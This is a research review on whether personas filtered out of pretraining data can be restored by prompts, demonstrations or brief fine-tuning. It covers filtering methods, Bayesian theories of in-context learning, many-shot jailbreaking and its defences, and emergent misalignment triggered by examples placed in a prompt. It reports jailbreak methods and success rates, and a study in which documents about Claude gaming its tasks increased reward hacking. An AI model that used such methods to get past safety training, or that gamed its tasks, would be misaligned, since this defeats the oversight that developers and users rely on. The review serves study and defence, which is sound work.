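# Restoring Personas Removed from Training Data by Prompts, Examples and Brief Fine-Tuning

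## What it means to remove a persona and bring it back

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, by predicting what comes next at every point in a very large collection of books, web pages, code and conversations. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct continuation more likely. The result is a base model, which developers usually train further to act as an assistant. Some developers also remove text from the collection before training starts, including writing by people they do not want the model to imitate, such as abusers, fraudsters or weapons makers. It is unclear how well this removal lasts, because a user can still describe such a person in a prompt, show the model samples of their writing, or train the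 model a little further.

Training data has many authors, and predicting the next words well depends on working out what sort of author is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires some internal picture of Obama, and that continuing a forum thread requires one of the participants' goals, personalities and ways of writing. They call the characters that a model learns to simulate personas. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define the term more narrowly, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has a single persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays the same. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) also assumes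 that authors fall into groups with similar beliefs and manner, and that a model infers the group from the text so far.

A removed persona is a kind of author whose own writing was kept out of pretraining, even though plenty of writing about such people remains. For example, a developer might remove the letters that confidence tricksters wrote to their victims but keep novels featuring tricksters and court reports of their trials.

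Whether the trickster can come back matters for an argument about how dangerous an imitator can be. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the people a model imitates set a limit on what it will do. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a model that did so would be imitating humans very poorly, and training discourages poor imitation. They apply the same reasoning to fiction. A model that continues a story about a world-conquering machine is imitating the story's human author, who does not know how to conquer the world. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2022) gives a more formal version, an upper bound on the probability of an event under the imitator if the event would have been unlikely with the human acting throughout. If the limit comes from the people in the data, removing the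 most harmful of them ought to lower it, but only if a prompt or a short training run cannot put them back. The argument covers only pure imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that keeping a reward-seeking agent close to a model that merely predicts a trusted policy does not reliably restrain the agent.

### What filters take out and what they leave

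Filtering is common, but developers disclose little about it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) surveyed 55 technical reports and sorted the filtering methods into eight kinds. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of any of these methods. In a more recent case, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer filtered out sexual content and scrubbed personal data, but postponed detection tailored to individual harms. Outsiders usually cannot establish which kinds of author are missing from a commercial model's training data, so most of the usable evidence has to come from models that researchers trained themselves.

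One way to remove text is to use a document classifier, a smaller model that scores every document. Minder and colleagues used one with a scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and counted scores of 3 or higher as harmful. These documents contained 27.6 billion tokens (word fragments), or 5.5% of the training text. Leakage, the harmful text that a filter misses, is hard to dismiss at this scale, because a classifier that missed 1% of these tokens would leave 276 million in place.

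Filtering with a list of terms takes less computation. The filter drops any sentence or document that contains a listed word. This works badly for the trickster, because his letters use ordinary courteous words while the court report is full of "fraud" and "swindle". A careless list would keep the letters and remove the report. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined the two methods to remove text related to biological threats. A term list passed about 91.6% of pretraining documents without further review, and a classifier examined only the rest. The classifier stage used an estimated 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. However, a document that covers the forbidden subject in unlisted words never reaches the classifier.

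A date limit drops everything written after a chosen year. It requires no judgement about content, but it removes a kind of author completely only if none existed before that year. A limit at 1900, for example, removes email fraudsters but not Victorian fraudsters. Later text can still get through when it is misdated, such as a modern introduction to an old book.

Quality filters can remove far more text than filters for harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters over web text that mentioned named people. The three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the text, and the two word lists removed at most 4.2%. The two quality filters, which discard text that does not resemble Wikipedia or a set of favoured web pages, removed between 11% and 45%. A developer may therefore remove a kind of author from the training data unintentionally.

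Harm filters also miss harmful text and flag text that people would keep. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. None of the four flagged 257,210 of the sentences, but a separate safety model classed 2,948 of these (about 1%) as toxic or demeaning. If that model was right, the filters missed them. Two human annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. That percentage probably overstates the error rate on ordinary text, because the researchers chose the sample to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

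### Text by an author and text about one

Many of these mistakes come from confusing the use of a word, such as writing a slur at someone, with the mention of it, such as reporting or condemning the slur. Classifiers often miss the difference, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives this as the reason they tend to mark replies to hate speech as hateful. The distinction also determines what material about a persona remains after filtering. Even a perfect filter on tricksters' own letters would leave the novels, journalism, victims' accounts and trial records, some of which quote the letters word for word. A developer could remove all of that too, but this would also remove information that helps the model recognise fraud.

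Text about an author can change how a model behaves even if it contains no example of the behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of the chatbots' replies. They then asked the models to respond as Pangolin. The models failed when the training text repeated one fixed sentence, but often succeeded when it contained 300 paraphrases of each description, and larger models did better. The models could already write German, so the descriptions only had to connect Pangolin's name to it. A court report may likewise connect the trickster's name to flattery and lying that the model learned from other people's writing.

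Dispositions can change in the same way. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated documents claiming that the AI model Claude often games its tasks, meaning that it scores well while defeating the purpose of the request. The documents discussed the habit without demonstrating it. Further training on them raised the rate of gaming from 4.7% to 9.1% in the largest model, and training on documents claiming the opposite lowered it to 3.5%. The researchers call the work preliminary. They used a very large amount of artificial text, and the results were not consistent across the smaller models. In one, the documents claiming that Claude games its tasks did not raise the rate, and in another, the documents claiming the opposite did not lower it. Realistic assistant training afterwards also removed the worst effects. Still, the findings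 are a reason to doubt that removing the letters alone removes the trickster.

### Three routes back

The simplest way to ask for the trickster is a description in the prompt. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, separate two properties of descriptions. Specificity is how much a description settles: an instruction to write "as an accountant" leaves most of the task open, and a step-by-step workflow leaves little. Reliability is the probability that the description is about the right task in the first place. A user who knows tricksters only from films can write a long, specific description of the wrong man. (Nguyen and colleagues also work out how many examples a description is worth, which belongs to the theory of prompting.)

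Demonstrations are worked examples placed in the prompt. For instance, a prompt might contain three of the trickster's letters followed by a new victim's name. Marks and colleagues mention an early case in which developers got a base model to act as a helpful assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Descriptions and demonstrations both work through in-context learning, in which the prompt changes the model's behaviour but not its weights, so a new conversation without that prompt starts from the old behaviour.

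Fine-tuning does change the weights. The finished model is trained further on a small, chosen dataset, perhaps a few hundred letters, and the change persists in every later conversation. According to Marks and colleagues, each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character would answer that way, so a small dataset could in principle call up a whole character that the model already represents. This counts as restoring a persona only if the dataset is small. If a developer leaves out a million letters and a tester then trains the model on a million letters, the tester has only moved the removed text to a later stage of training.

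### Style, disposition, knowledge and skill

"The trickster is back" can describe different outcomes. The model may have recovered features of his style, such as the warm opening, the apology for writing to a stranger and the hint of urgency. Style is fairly easy to score. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) assigned personas to AI agents and trained a simple classifier on fragments of the agents' words to guess who had written each post. The classifier picked the right persona out of 43 in 32.6% of cases, against 2.3% by chance. The personas therefore left clear traces in wording and topic, but a classifier of this kind cannot detect whether an agent also held its persona's values. *Beyond Profile* (2025), on imitating the Chinese writer Lu Xun, also separates style from values, and treats worldview and ethical outlook as something that biographical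 facts and conversational patterns do not supply.

Disposition is what the model tends to choose or say. A model that has recovered the disposition of a trickster who lies for money should also lie for money in situations that don't involve letter-writing. Minder and colleagues test for dispositions with two-choice dilemmas. In one, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated, and must either report the fabrication or hide it so that patients keep the drug. They compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two options, so they can measure a preference even in models that would avoid choosing.

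The trickster's knowledge and skill include knowing whom to approach, how long to wait before mentioning money, and what to write when the victim becomes suspicious. Marks and colleagues stress that a model can try to play a character but lack the ability to do it successfully. The surviving novels probably help least with this part. A novel can portray a perfectly charming and ruthless trickster without describing a scheme that would work on a real person, because the novelist also decides how the victim responds. A detailed trial record might teach more. If a prompt sets out the whole scheme step by step, the skill has come from whoever wrote the prompt.

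### A sound test

A sound test of whether a prompt or fine-tuning restores a persona needs two models trained alike, except that one had the relevant text removed. If only the filtered model is tested and it writes a convincing fraudulent letter when asked, that proves little, because nobody knows how well it would have done without the filter. Minder and colleagues gave both models the same documents in the same order but left the harmful ones out of the filtered model's training loss, so it never learned to predict them. The tester then measures each model with and without the prompt or fine-tuning, which must be identical for both models.

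Suppose the score is the share of replies to a victim that expert graders accept as a trickster's work. The numbers are invented.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 5% | 45% |
| Unfiltered model | 20% | 55% |

With the same help, the unfiltered model reaches 55%, so full recovery means reaching 55%. The filtered model rose from 5% to 45%, recovering 40 of the 50 points. The remaining 10 points are how much the filter still lowers the score when someone uses this particular help. If the unfiltered model had reached 95%, the same 45% would be a much weaker recovery, 40 points out of 90.

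The remaining number, the unfiltered model's score without help, is needed to work out how much the filter changed unprompted behaviour. If that score is 20%, the filter lowered unprompted behaviour by 15 points. If it were 5%, the filter would have made no difference to unprompted behaviour, and the 40 points would measure the strength of the prompt, with little evidence that a persona was lost and restored. If it were 50%, the filter would have suppressed something the model did readily, and the help would have restored most of it. The fraction recovered is 40 out of 50 in all three cases, so a study that reports only the fraction omits how much the filter changed unprompted behaviour.

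Each level of success needs its own four measurements. A prompt could restore 40 of 50 points on style but only 5 of 50 on skill, and averaging the two would hide that difference.

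## Theory: what a prompt can and cannot add

If a filtered model starts to write like the trickster when three of his letters are in its prompt, the ability could come from what the model had already learned, from the letters, or from both. Theories of in-context learning differ on how much comes from each, and the best-developed one attributes nearly all of it to what the model had already learned.

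### A mixture of sources

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) suppose that each pretraining document comes from one hidden source, and that some sources are more common than others. The model has to infer the source from the opening lines, just as it infers an author. Their example is a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off after Marie Curie's name. Biographies usually go from a name to a nationality, so the examples point to biography as the source, and "Polish" becomes the most likely next word. The model had already learned the fact about Curie, and the examples only indicated which kind of text to continue.

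The account is Bayesian, which means that the model starts with a prior probability for every source and revises it according to how well each source explains the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | source, prompt) × p(source | prompt)

p(source | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | source) × p(source)

The sum runs over all the sources. A prompt can change the revised probability of each source, but it cannot add a source to the list.

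Xie and colleagues proved that the model's best guess converges on the right answer as examples accumulate, provided that the examples distinguish their source from every other source strongly enough to outweigh the unusual format. The format is unusual because ordinary documents do not string unrelated examples together. The researchers also generated an artificial language with this structure and trained small networks of two designs on it. Both designs learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the hidden sources in the data.

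### The theorem on bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, sort the sources into two groups and write the unprompted model's distribution over text as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is everything else, and α is the prior probability of the bad part. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good).

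The theorem makes three assumptions. The weight α must be above zero. The bad part's average score must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Each new sentence sampled from the bad part must also favour P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, however many sentences came before. β is measured in nats, the unit for the natural logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

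Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the model's average score to within ε of γ or lower, and the number of sentences it needs is at most

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The proof builds the prompt by sampling sentences from P₋. Each sentence adds at least β nats on average, so a smaller α only lengthens the prompt. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Meta's chat model Llama 2 13B that they had fine-tuned on statements showing the bad behaviour. Prompts sampled from the copy made the original model behave badly after about three sentences, close to the length their fitted curve implied.

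The guarantee covers only the score of the next sentence. That may be enough for the trickster's disposition, but whether the sentence would fool a victim depends on how much skill P₋ contains.

### Counting demonstrations

A simplified calculation gives the number of demonstrations a user would need. Let w be the persona's prior weight and d the average evidence in one demonstration, in nats. The odds in favour of the persona start at w/(1 − w), and each demonstration multiplies them by e^d. After n demonstrations the odds are

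w/(1 − w) × e^(nd)

Setting this to 1, for even odds, gives n = ln((1 − w)/w)/d, which for small w is very nearly ln(1/w)/d.

Suppose w is one in a million and d is 0.5, so that each letter multiplies the trickster's odds by about 1.65. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, and dividing by 0.5 gives about 28 demonstrations. Cutting w by another factor of 100 adds 4.6 nats, which is only about 9 more demonstrations. The evidence per demonstration matters far more than the starting weight:

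| Prior weight w | Demonstrations at d = 0.1 | At d = 0.5 | At d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 46 | 9 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92 | 18 | 5 |
| 1 in a million | 138 | 28 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 million | 184 | 37 | 9 |
| Zero | No number suffices | No number suffices | No number suffices |

If the harmful 5.5% of Minder and colleagues' training text all came from one persona, giving it a prior weight of 5.5%, a user would need about 6 demonstrations at d = 0.5. A filter that caught 99% of the harmful text would raise this only to about 15, which is discouraging for a developer.

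The same arithmetic applies to descriptions. If a one-line description is 1,000 times as likely to precede a trickster's words as anyone else's, it contributes 6.9 nats, as much as 14 demonstrations. A description that is unreliable in Nguyen and colleagues' sense may instead add those nats to the wrong persona's weight.

The thirtieth letter is probably less informative than the first, because later letters mostly repeat what earlier ones established, but the calculation treats them as equally informative. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with no persona removed. They gave it up to 128 demonstrations of how a persona, such as a psychopath or a narcissist, would answer yes-or-no questions about itself. Like the calculation above, their formula adds the evidence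 to the prior log-odds, but the evidence follows a power law and grows more slowly than the number of demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations increased, the model's answers changed little at first, then switched quickly and levelled off. The formula's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on held-out data.

Filtering is more useful if the evidence grows more slowly with the number of demonstrations. If, for illustration, it grew only with the square root of that number, about 760 demonstrations would be needed instead of 28, and the further hundredfold cut in w would add about 590 instead of 9.

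### When the weight is zero

Xie and colleagues assume that the model already has the source behind the prompt and gives every source some prior weight. Wolf and colleagues likewise require α to be above zero. No prompt can bring out a source with zero weight, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. If the mixture account is right, a developer who wants to rule out the trickster must reduce the trickster's weight to exactly zero.

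Leakage and quoted letters make that hard. One could also object that no behaviour ever has zero weight, since a language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability. I think this objection fails because the theorem requires a component that stays bad after every prompt. A model can give each of the trickster's sentences a tiny probability and still lack a trickster character that can answer a suspicious victim.

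A few leaked documents might also keep the weight above zero without being enough for the network to learn a usable persona. The formula accounts for how rarely the trickster appears but assumes the network has learned him fully. A network that saw fifty of his letters may have learned only a rough version of him.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) separates these two quantities, using one set of parameters for the prior weight of each task and another for how well the model predicts examples of it. The paper compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained as an assistant. Assistant training had lowered the prior weight of harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn that behaviour from a prompt just as well. Filtering acts earlier and should reduce both quantities, so the known failures of assistant training under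 long prompts may not carry over to it.

### Does a trained network work like a mixture?

Calling the training text a mixture assumes little, since any collection of text can be written as a sum over its sources. It is a stronger claim that the trained network keeps those sources separate and only reweights them.

A good fit to a curve is weak evidence for that claim. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with three other formulas on small models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial language. A logistic formula, which assumes nothing about sources, fitted the complete data slightly better. The Bayesian law did best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

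Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the claim more directly in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data, which statisticians call the martingale property. In three experiments, language models violated this property, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. But a model could fail this strict test and still roughly reweight its sources, so the result does not settle whether a network can produce a source that had no weight at all.

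### Experiments on small transformers

Because nobody can list all the sources in a language model's training data, researchers have trained small transformers (the type of network used in current language models) on artificial problems where they control every source.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested transformers on linear regression. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The prompt shows up to 16 inputs with their outputs, each output being the sum of the input's numbers multiplied by those weights, plus some noise, and the model must predict the next output. The researchers varied the number of different lists used in training. With up to about 64, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian predictor that gives probability only to the training lists, and it did badly on new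 ones. The behaviour switched between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Above that threshold, more training brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, a standard method that works for any list, and it could solve tasks that were absent from its training data.

This is clear evidence against pure reweighting, but the setup resembles filtering only loosely. The researchers drew the new lists from the same bell-shaped distribution as the training lists, so no particular region was missing from training, as one would be after filtering out one kind of author.

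Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, found much less flexibility in a transformer trained on straight lines and sine waves. It predicted well when given points from either a line or a wave. When given points from a weighted sum of the two, it predicted reasonably if one dominated and erratically if both contributed substantially. This failure is relevant to whether a model could build the trickster by combining a novelist's charm with an accountant's knowledge of money. However, this transformer was trained on only two families of functions, which put little pressure on it to learn a general way of combining them.

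The same researchers also tested very slow and very fast waves, which made up fewer than one in ten million training examples. The transformer handled moderately rare frequencies but failed as they became more extreme. An ideal Bayesian with the same prior could still identify such a wave from enough noise-free points. So even when a source made up a small share of the training data, a prompt could not always bring it out, which is a reason not to apply the demonstration formula directly to leaked text.

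Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, deliberately left out a region of tasks, which is closer to filtering. Their tasks were directions in a ten-dimensional space. They trained each transformer only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one, then tested it on the others. A strict Bayesian could at best pick the training direction nearest to the test direction. The transformers beat that limit, and those trained on directions up to about 120° or more from the fixed one did about equally well in every direction.

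The 120° result is less impressive than it sounds because, in ten dimensions, the directions within 120° of a fixed one make up about 94% of all directions, so these transformers filled a gap of about 6%. With noisy data, the switch came at about 135°, which leaves a gap of less than 1%. Transformers trained on angles up to 45°, which cover less than 1% of directions, showed some ability outside their region but had much larger errors there. Every missing task was also a weighted sum, like the training tasks.

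Two later studies help explain why the experiments disagree. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) examined three kinds of artificial problem and modelled a transformer's behaviour as a weighted average of two strategies. One memorises the training tasks, and the other works for any task of the same general kind. Memorising fits the training data better but gets more complex with every added task, so training on many different tasks favours the general strategy. With an intermediate number of tasks, the general strategy appears first, then gives way to memorising as training continues.

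Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the two strategies in separate circuits of a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. One circuit identifies which known process produced the prompt and retrieves its stored probabilities. The other estimates the probabilities from the prompt, which requires a longer prompt. They describe two thresholds in the variety of training processes. The network memorises below the lower threshold, generalises for a time and then memorises between the two, and keeps generalising above the upper one.

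A large web collection contains text by an enormous variety of authors, which might be enough variety for a language model to learn a new persona from the prompt. But a persona is far more complicated than a ten-symbol process or a list of eight numbers, and nobody knows what the thresholds are for personas.

*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) tested prompts that contained examples of simple tasks along with a few examples of a task combining them. The simple examples did not help as expected. Explicitly matching each example to its step in the combined task can help, so a user who wants to build a trickster from parts may have to explain how the parts fit together.

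### Three accounts and their predictions

The trickster could come back in three ways. In reweighting, he survived the filter with a small weight and the prompt raises it; Marks and colleagues' persona selection model extends a similar idea to fine-tuning. In recombination, he is gone, but the model assembles him from traits it learned from other authors. In learning anew, the model works out his habits from the prompt alone. The accounts predict different results:

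| Test | Reweighting | Recombination | Learning anew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the last leaked letters | He stops returning | Little change | Little change |
| Also remove other authors who share his traits | Little change | He returns weakly or not at all | Little change |
| Give a short description and no letters | Can be enough | Can be enough if it names the traits | Adds little beyond its own content |
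| Test behaviour that the prompt does not show | Matches the real trickster | Follows from the borrowed traits | Falls back on the model's usual behaviour |
| Use an invented persona found in no text | Fails | Works if its traits are familiar | Works with enough demonstrations |

The most useful test of skill is behaviour that the prompt does not show. A tester could put only the trickster's opening letters in the prompt and then have the victim grow suspicious. If the prompt works by reweighting, the model's reply should resemble what real tricksters write at that point. The tester can check this against letters kept out of both the training data and the prompt. A recombined trickster might answer like a salesman or a character in a novel. A model that had learned only from the opening letters would copy their tone but have no particular plan.

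Another test is to compare the filtered model with a matched unfiltered one. If the filter changed only the persona's prior weight, the filtered model should follow the same curve but need more demonstrations to reach each score. If the filter cut the prior weight a hundredfold and each demonstration adds 0.5 nats of evidence, the filtered model would need about 9 more demonstrations, and both models would level off at the same score. If the filtered model levels off lower, the filter also removed some of the persona's content.

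An invented persona that appears in no training text, but has habits as complicated as the trickster's, provides a baseline for both tests. If the filtered model picks up the invented persona as quickly as the trickster, then the trickster's reappearance is not evidence that any part of that persona survived the filter.

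## Prompting experiments on models with nothing removed

Most prompting experiments have used ordinary models, whose training data probably included plenty of text by the kind of person in the prompt. In the matched-pair test, these experiments provide results only for the unfiltered model. They measure how strongly and faithfully a prompt brings out a persona that was already in the training data. A filtered model would rarely do better with the same prompt, so the results give a rough upper limit on what to expect from one, but they can't show whether prompting restores a removed persona.

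### Many demonstrations

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, gave chat models prompts containing hundreds of demonstrations of behaviour that developers had trained the models to avoid. (Jailbreaking means getting past that training.) The effect of adding demonstrations followed a power law:

−ln p(n) = Cn^(−α) + K

Here p(n) is the probability that the model assigns to an unwanted reply after n demonstrations. The left-hand side is large when the reply is unlikely and zero when it is certain. C sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, α sets how quickly further demonstrations change that, and K sets the level at which they stop helping. The first row of this table uses invented values, and each of the other rows changes one number to the user's disadvantage:

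| | 1 demonstration | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 1.8% | 37% | 78% | 94% |
| C raised to 8 | 0.03% | 14% | 61% | 88% |
| α lowered to 0.25 | 1.8% | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| K raised to 1 | 0.7% | 14% | 29% | 35% |

At 16 demonstrations the three changes look identical. With the larger C, a user can reach any probability on the original curve by supplying four times as many demonstrations. With the smaller α, reaching 78% takes 65,536 demonstrations instead of 256. With K at 1, the probability of the reply never exceeds 37%. A lower prior weight for the trickster roughly corresponds to a larger C, and lost content to a larger K, so an experimenter could not tell the two apart using short prompts.

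Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the same research, adds that larger models often needed fewer demonstrations. It also reports that models improved on some harmless tasks along the same kind of power law. If a model picks up harmless tasks in the same way, a power law for the trickster is no evidence that the model already knew him.

The shape of the curve doesn't identify the mechanism either. When Arora and colleagues compared the formulas again on seven assistant models from the Gemma and Llama families, the power law and the Bayesian law fitted about equally well, with average errors of 0.168 and 0.163.

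Anil and colleagues found that training a model to refuse such prompts raised C but did not change α, so the model still gave harmful replies once the prompt was long enough. Anthropic found that classifying and modifying the prompt before the model reads it worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but got a different result for the training defence. They trained the model on about 4,000 examples, which mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot prompts that end in a proper reply. Two AI judges then rated its answers to new prompts. In the test where demonstrations showed an assistant insulting the user, the original model replied inappropriately 2% of the time with no demonstrations, 42% with four and 96–97% with 48. After training,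 the rate with 48 was at most 3%. On three sets of harmful questions, training cut the rate from 21–46% to 4% or less.

The training also flattened the slope on all four sets, which Ackerman and Panickssery credit to the wider variety of prompt formats in their training data. Some slope remained on one set of harmful questions, and they projected that the trained model would start to fail at about 256 demonstrations, roughly four times as much text as it could read at once. Nobody has checked that projection, and the model is small, so the disagreement over slopes is unresolved for larger models with longer prompts.

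The trained model could learn an unrelated number puzzle from examples as well as before, so the training had blocked particular behaviours without weakening in-context learning in general. A filtered model that resists many demonstrations may therefore do so because of this kind of training rather than the filtering.

None of these rates measures skill. Insulting someone takes very little skill, and the judges assessed only whether an answer was appropriate, not how thorough or clever it was.

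### Reading a persona and continuing it

Many-shot tests usually measure the behaviour shown in the demonstrations, but a restored persona should also affect the model's answers on other topics. Researchers first saw this kind of spread in fine-tuned models, where narrow examples of bad conduct led to broadly harmful answers, and named it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2026) found that narrow examples in a prompt can have the same effect. The paper explains this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and instructions to put the context first made the effect stronger.

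That left it unclear whether the model changes because of the harmful text itself or because it is prompted to continue in the same way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* by giving Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, in two forms. In one, the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to earlier questions, and the model had to supply the next answer. In the other, the same words appeared as excerpts from documents. The model then answered 64 questions, and a second model scored each answer for harmfulness and coherence.

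Across ten sets of advice, the demonstrations led to broadly misaligned answers 30.6% of the time for finance and 32.3% for sports, compared with 0.6% and 0.8% for the documents. The gaps shrank only slightly on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money, danger, health or crime. Human raters who did not know which framing had produced each answer found a similar difference in a sample of 320. For a question about loneliness after a move abroad, the demonstrations led the model to recommend ending all communication with friends and family at home, while the documents led it to suggest learning a few basic phrases.

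Liu and colleagues then varied the framing in smaller steps, using a single set of finance advice:

| How the advice appeared | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Assistant demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A record of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same record, with a request to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
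| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself, and the request to continue was not enough either. On the 35 unrelated questions, the request produced misaligned answers 54.3% of the time with the harmful advice and never with harmless advice of the same length.

The mixture account can explain this. The model has to infer who will write the next words, and that may not be the author of the words it has just read. When a court report quotes one of the trickster's letters, the quotation is strong evidence about who wrote the letter, but the reporter will probably write the next sentence. A model could therefore recognise the trickster and still write as the reporter. A request to continue in the same manner makes the trickster the likely next author.

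Putting a missing author's writing into the prompt is therefore a weak test of whether prompting can restore his persona. A filtered model might fail because the persona is gone or because the prompt didn't elicit it. The tester should ask the model to continue as that author, after checking that this request works on the unfiltered model.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the data also fit a simpler explanation that does not require a persona. A model that follows instructions will copy bad behaviour on request just as it copies good behaviour. For fine-tuned models, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

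In this experiment, descriptions worked better than examples. When Liu and colleagues described a misaligned persona and gave no examples, Gemini produced misaligned answers 68.8% of the time in the finance version and 42.2% in the sports version. With eight demonstrations, the rates were 41.4% and 23.4%. A short description can evidently have a larger effect than eight demonstrations if the model's training data described such people, though here too some of the effect may come from the model simply following instructions.

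Results varied widely between models. On the finance advice, xAI's Grok 4.1 had a gap of only 10.9 points between demonstrations and documents. Its answers also depended on where the advice appeared to come from. With a request to continue, 35.2% of its answers were misaligned when the finance advice appeared as its own earlier replies, but only 1.0% were when the same advice appeared as the output of an outside tool. The figures for Gemini were 52.4% and 44.8%.

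GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers under either framing, but with only 32 answers per condition, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Several older open models from the Qwen and Mistral families also showed no consistent gap between the framings, even with 128 demonstrations. Gemini's rates of misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to zero when a system message, an instruction that ranks above the user's, marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence.

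Longer prompts did not strengthen the effect. Gemini's rate for finance fell from about 40% with two to eight demonstrations to 7.8% with 64, while its refusals increased. This is the opposite of the many-shot curve. Liu and colleagues used one set of examples for this comparison, so they can't tell whether the number or the choice of examples caused the fall. Even so, testers should not assume that the longest prompt has the strongest effect.

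### How well models play villains

A model can adopt a harmful persona and still play it badly. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, measured this with Moral RolePlay, a benchmark of 800 characters from fiction, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompt gives the model a description of the character and a scene, with no demonstrations, and asks it to act the part. Another language model lists the places where the performance contradicts the character's traits and rates each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

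S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D_m + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the ratings, D_m is the worst single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks.

Across all the models, moral paragons such as Jean Valjean averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop therefore appears once characters are selfish, and malice lowers the score by only another 0.09. Yi and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworded the prompt, and letting the models reason before answering did not improve the villains' scores.

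One example from the benchmark is relevant to the trickster, who will not get any money if he loses his temper in the second letter. Two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel meet outside a tower and are supposed to probe each other with charm and veiled provocation. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with open insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score at 2.96, kept them scheming.

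Yi and colleagues attribute the models' weak portrayals of villains to safety training, and some of their results are consistent with this. When models played villains, the traits that drew the highest penalties were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, all of which assistant training discourages. Claude models ranked first or second in a general ranking of chat models but between 10th and 16th out of 18 at playing villains.

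However, Yi and colleagues tested no base models, so they never compared a model before and after safety training. Some of their other results fit their explanation less well. The average penalty was higher for loyal heroes (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33), and higher still for loyal villains (3.74). Qwen3-Max, rather than a Claude model, ranked last at playing villains.

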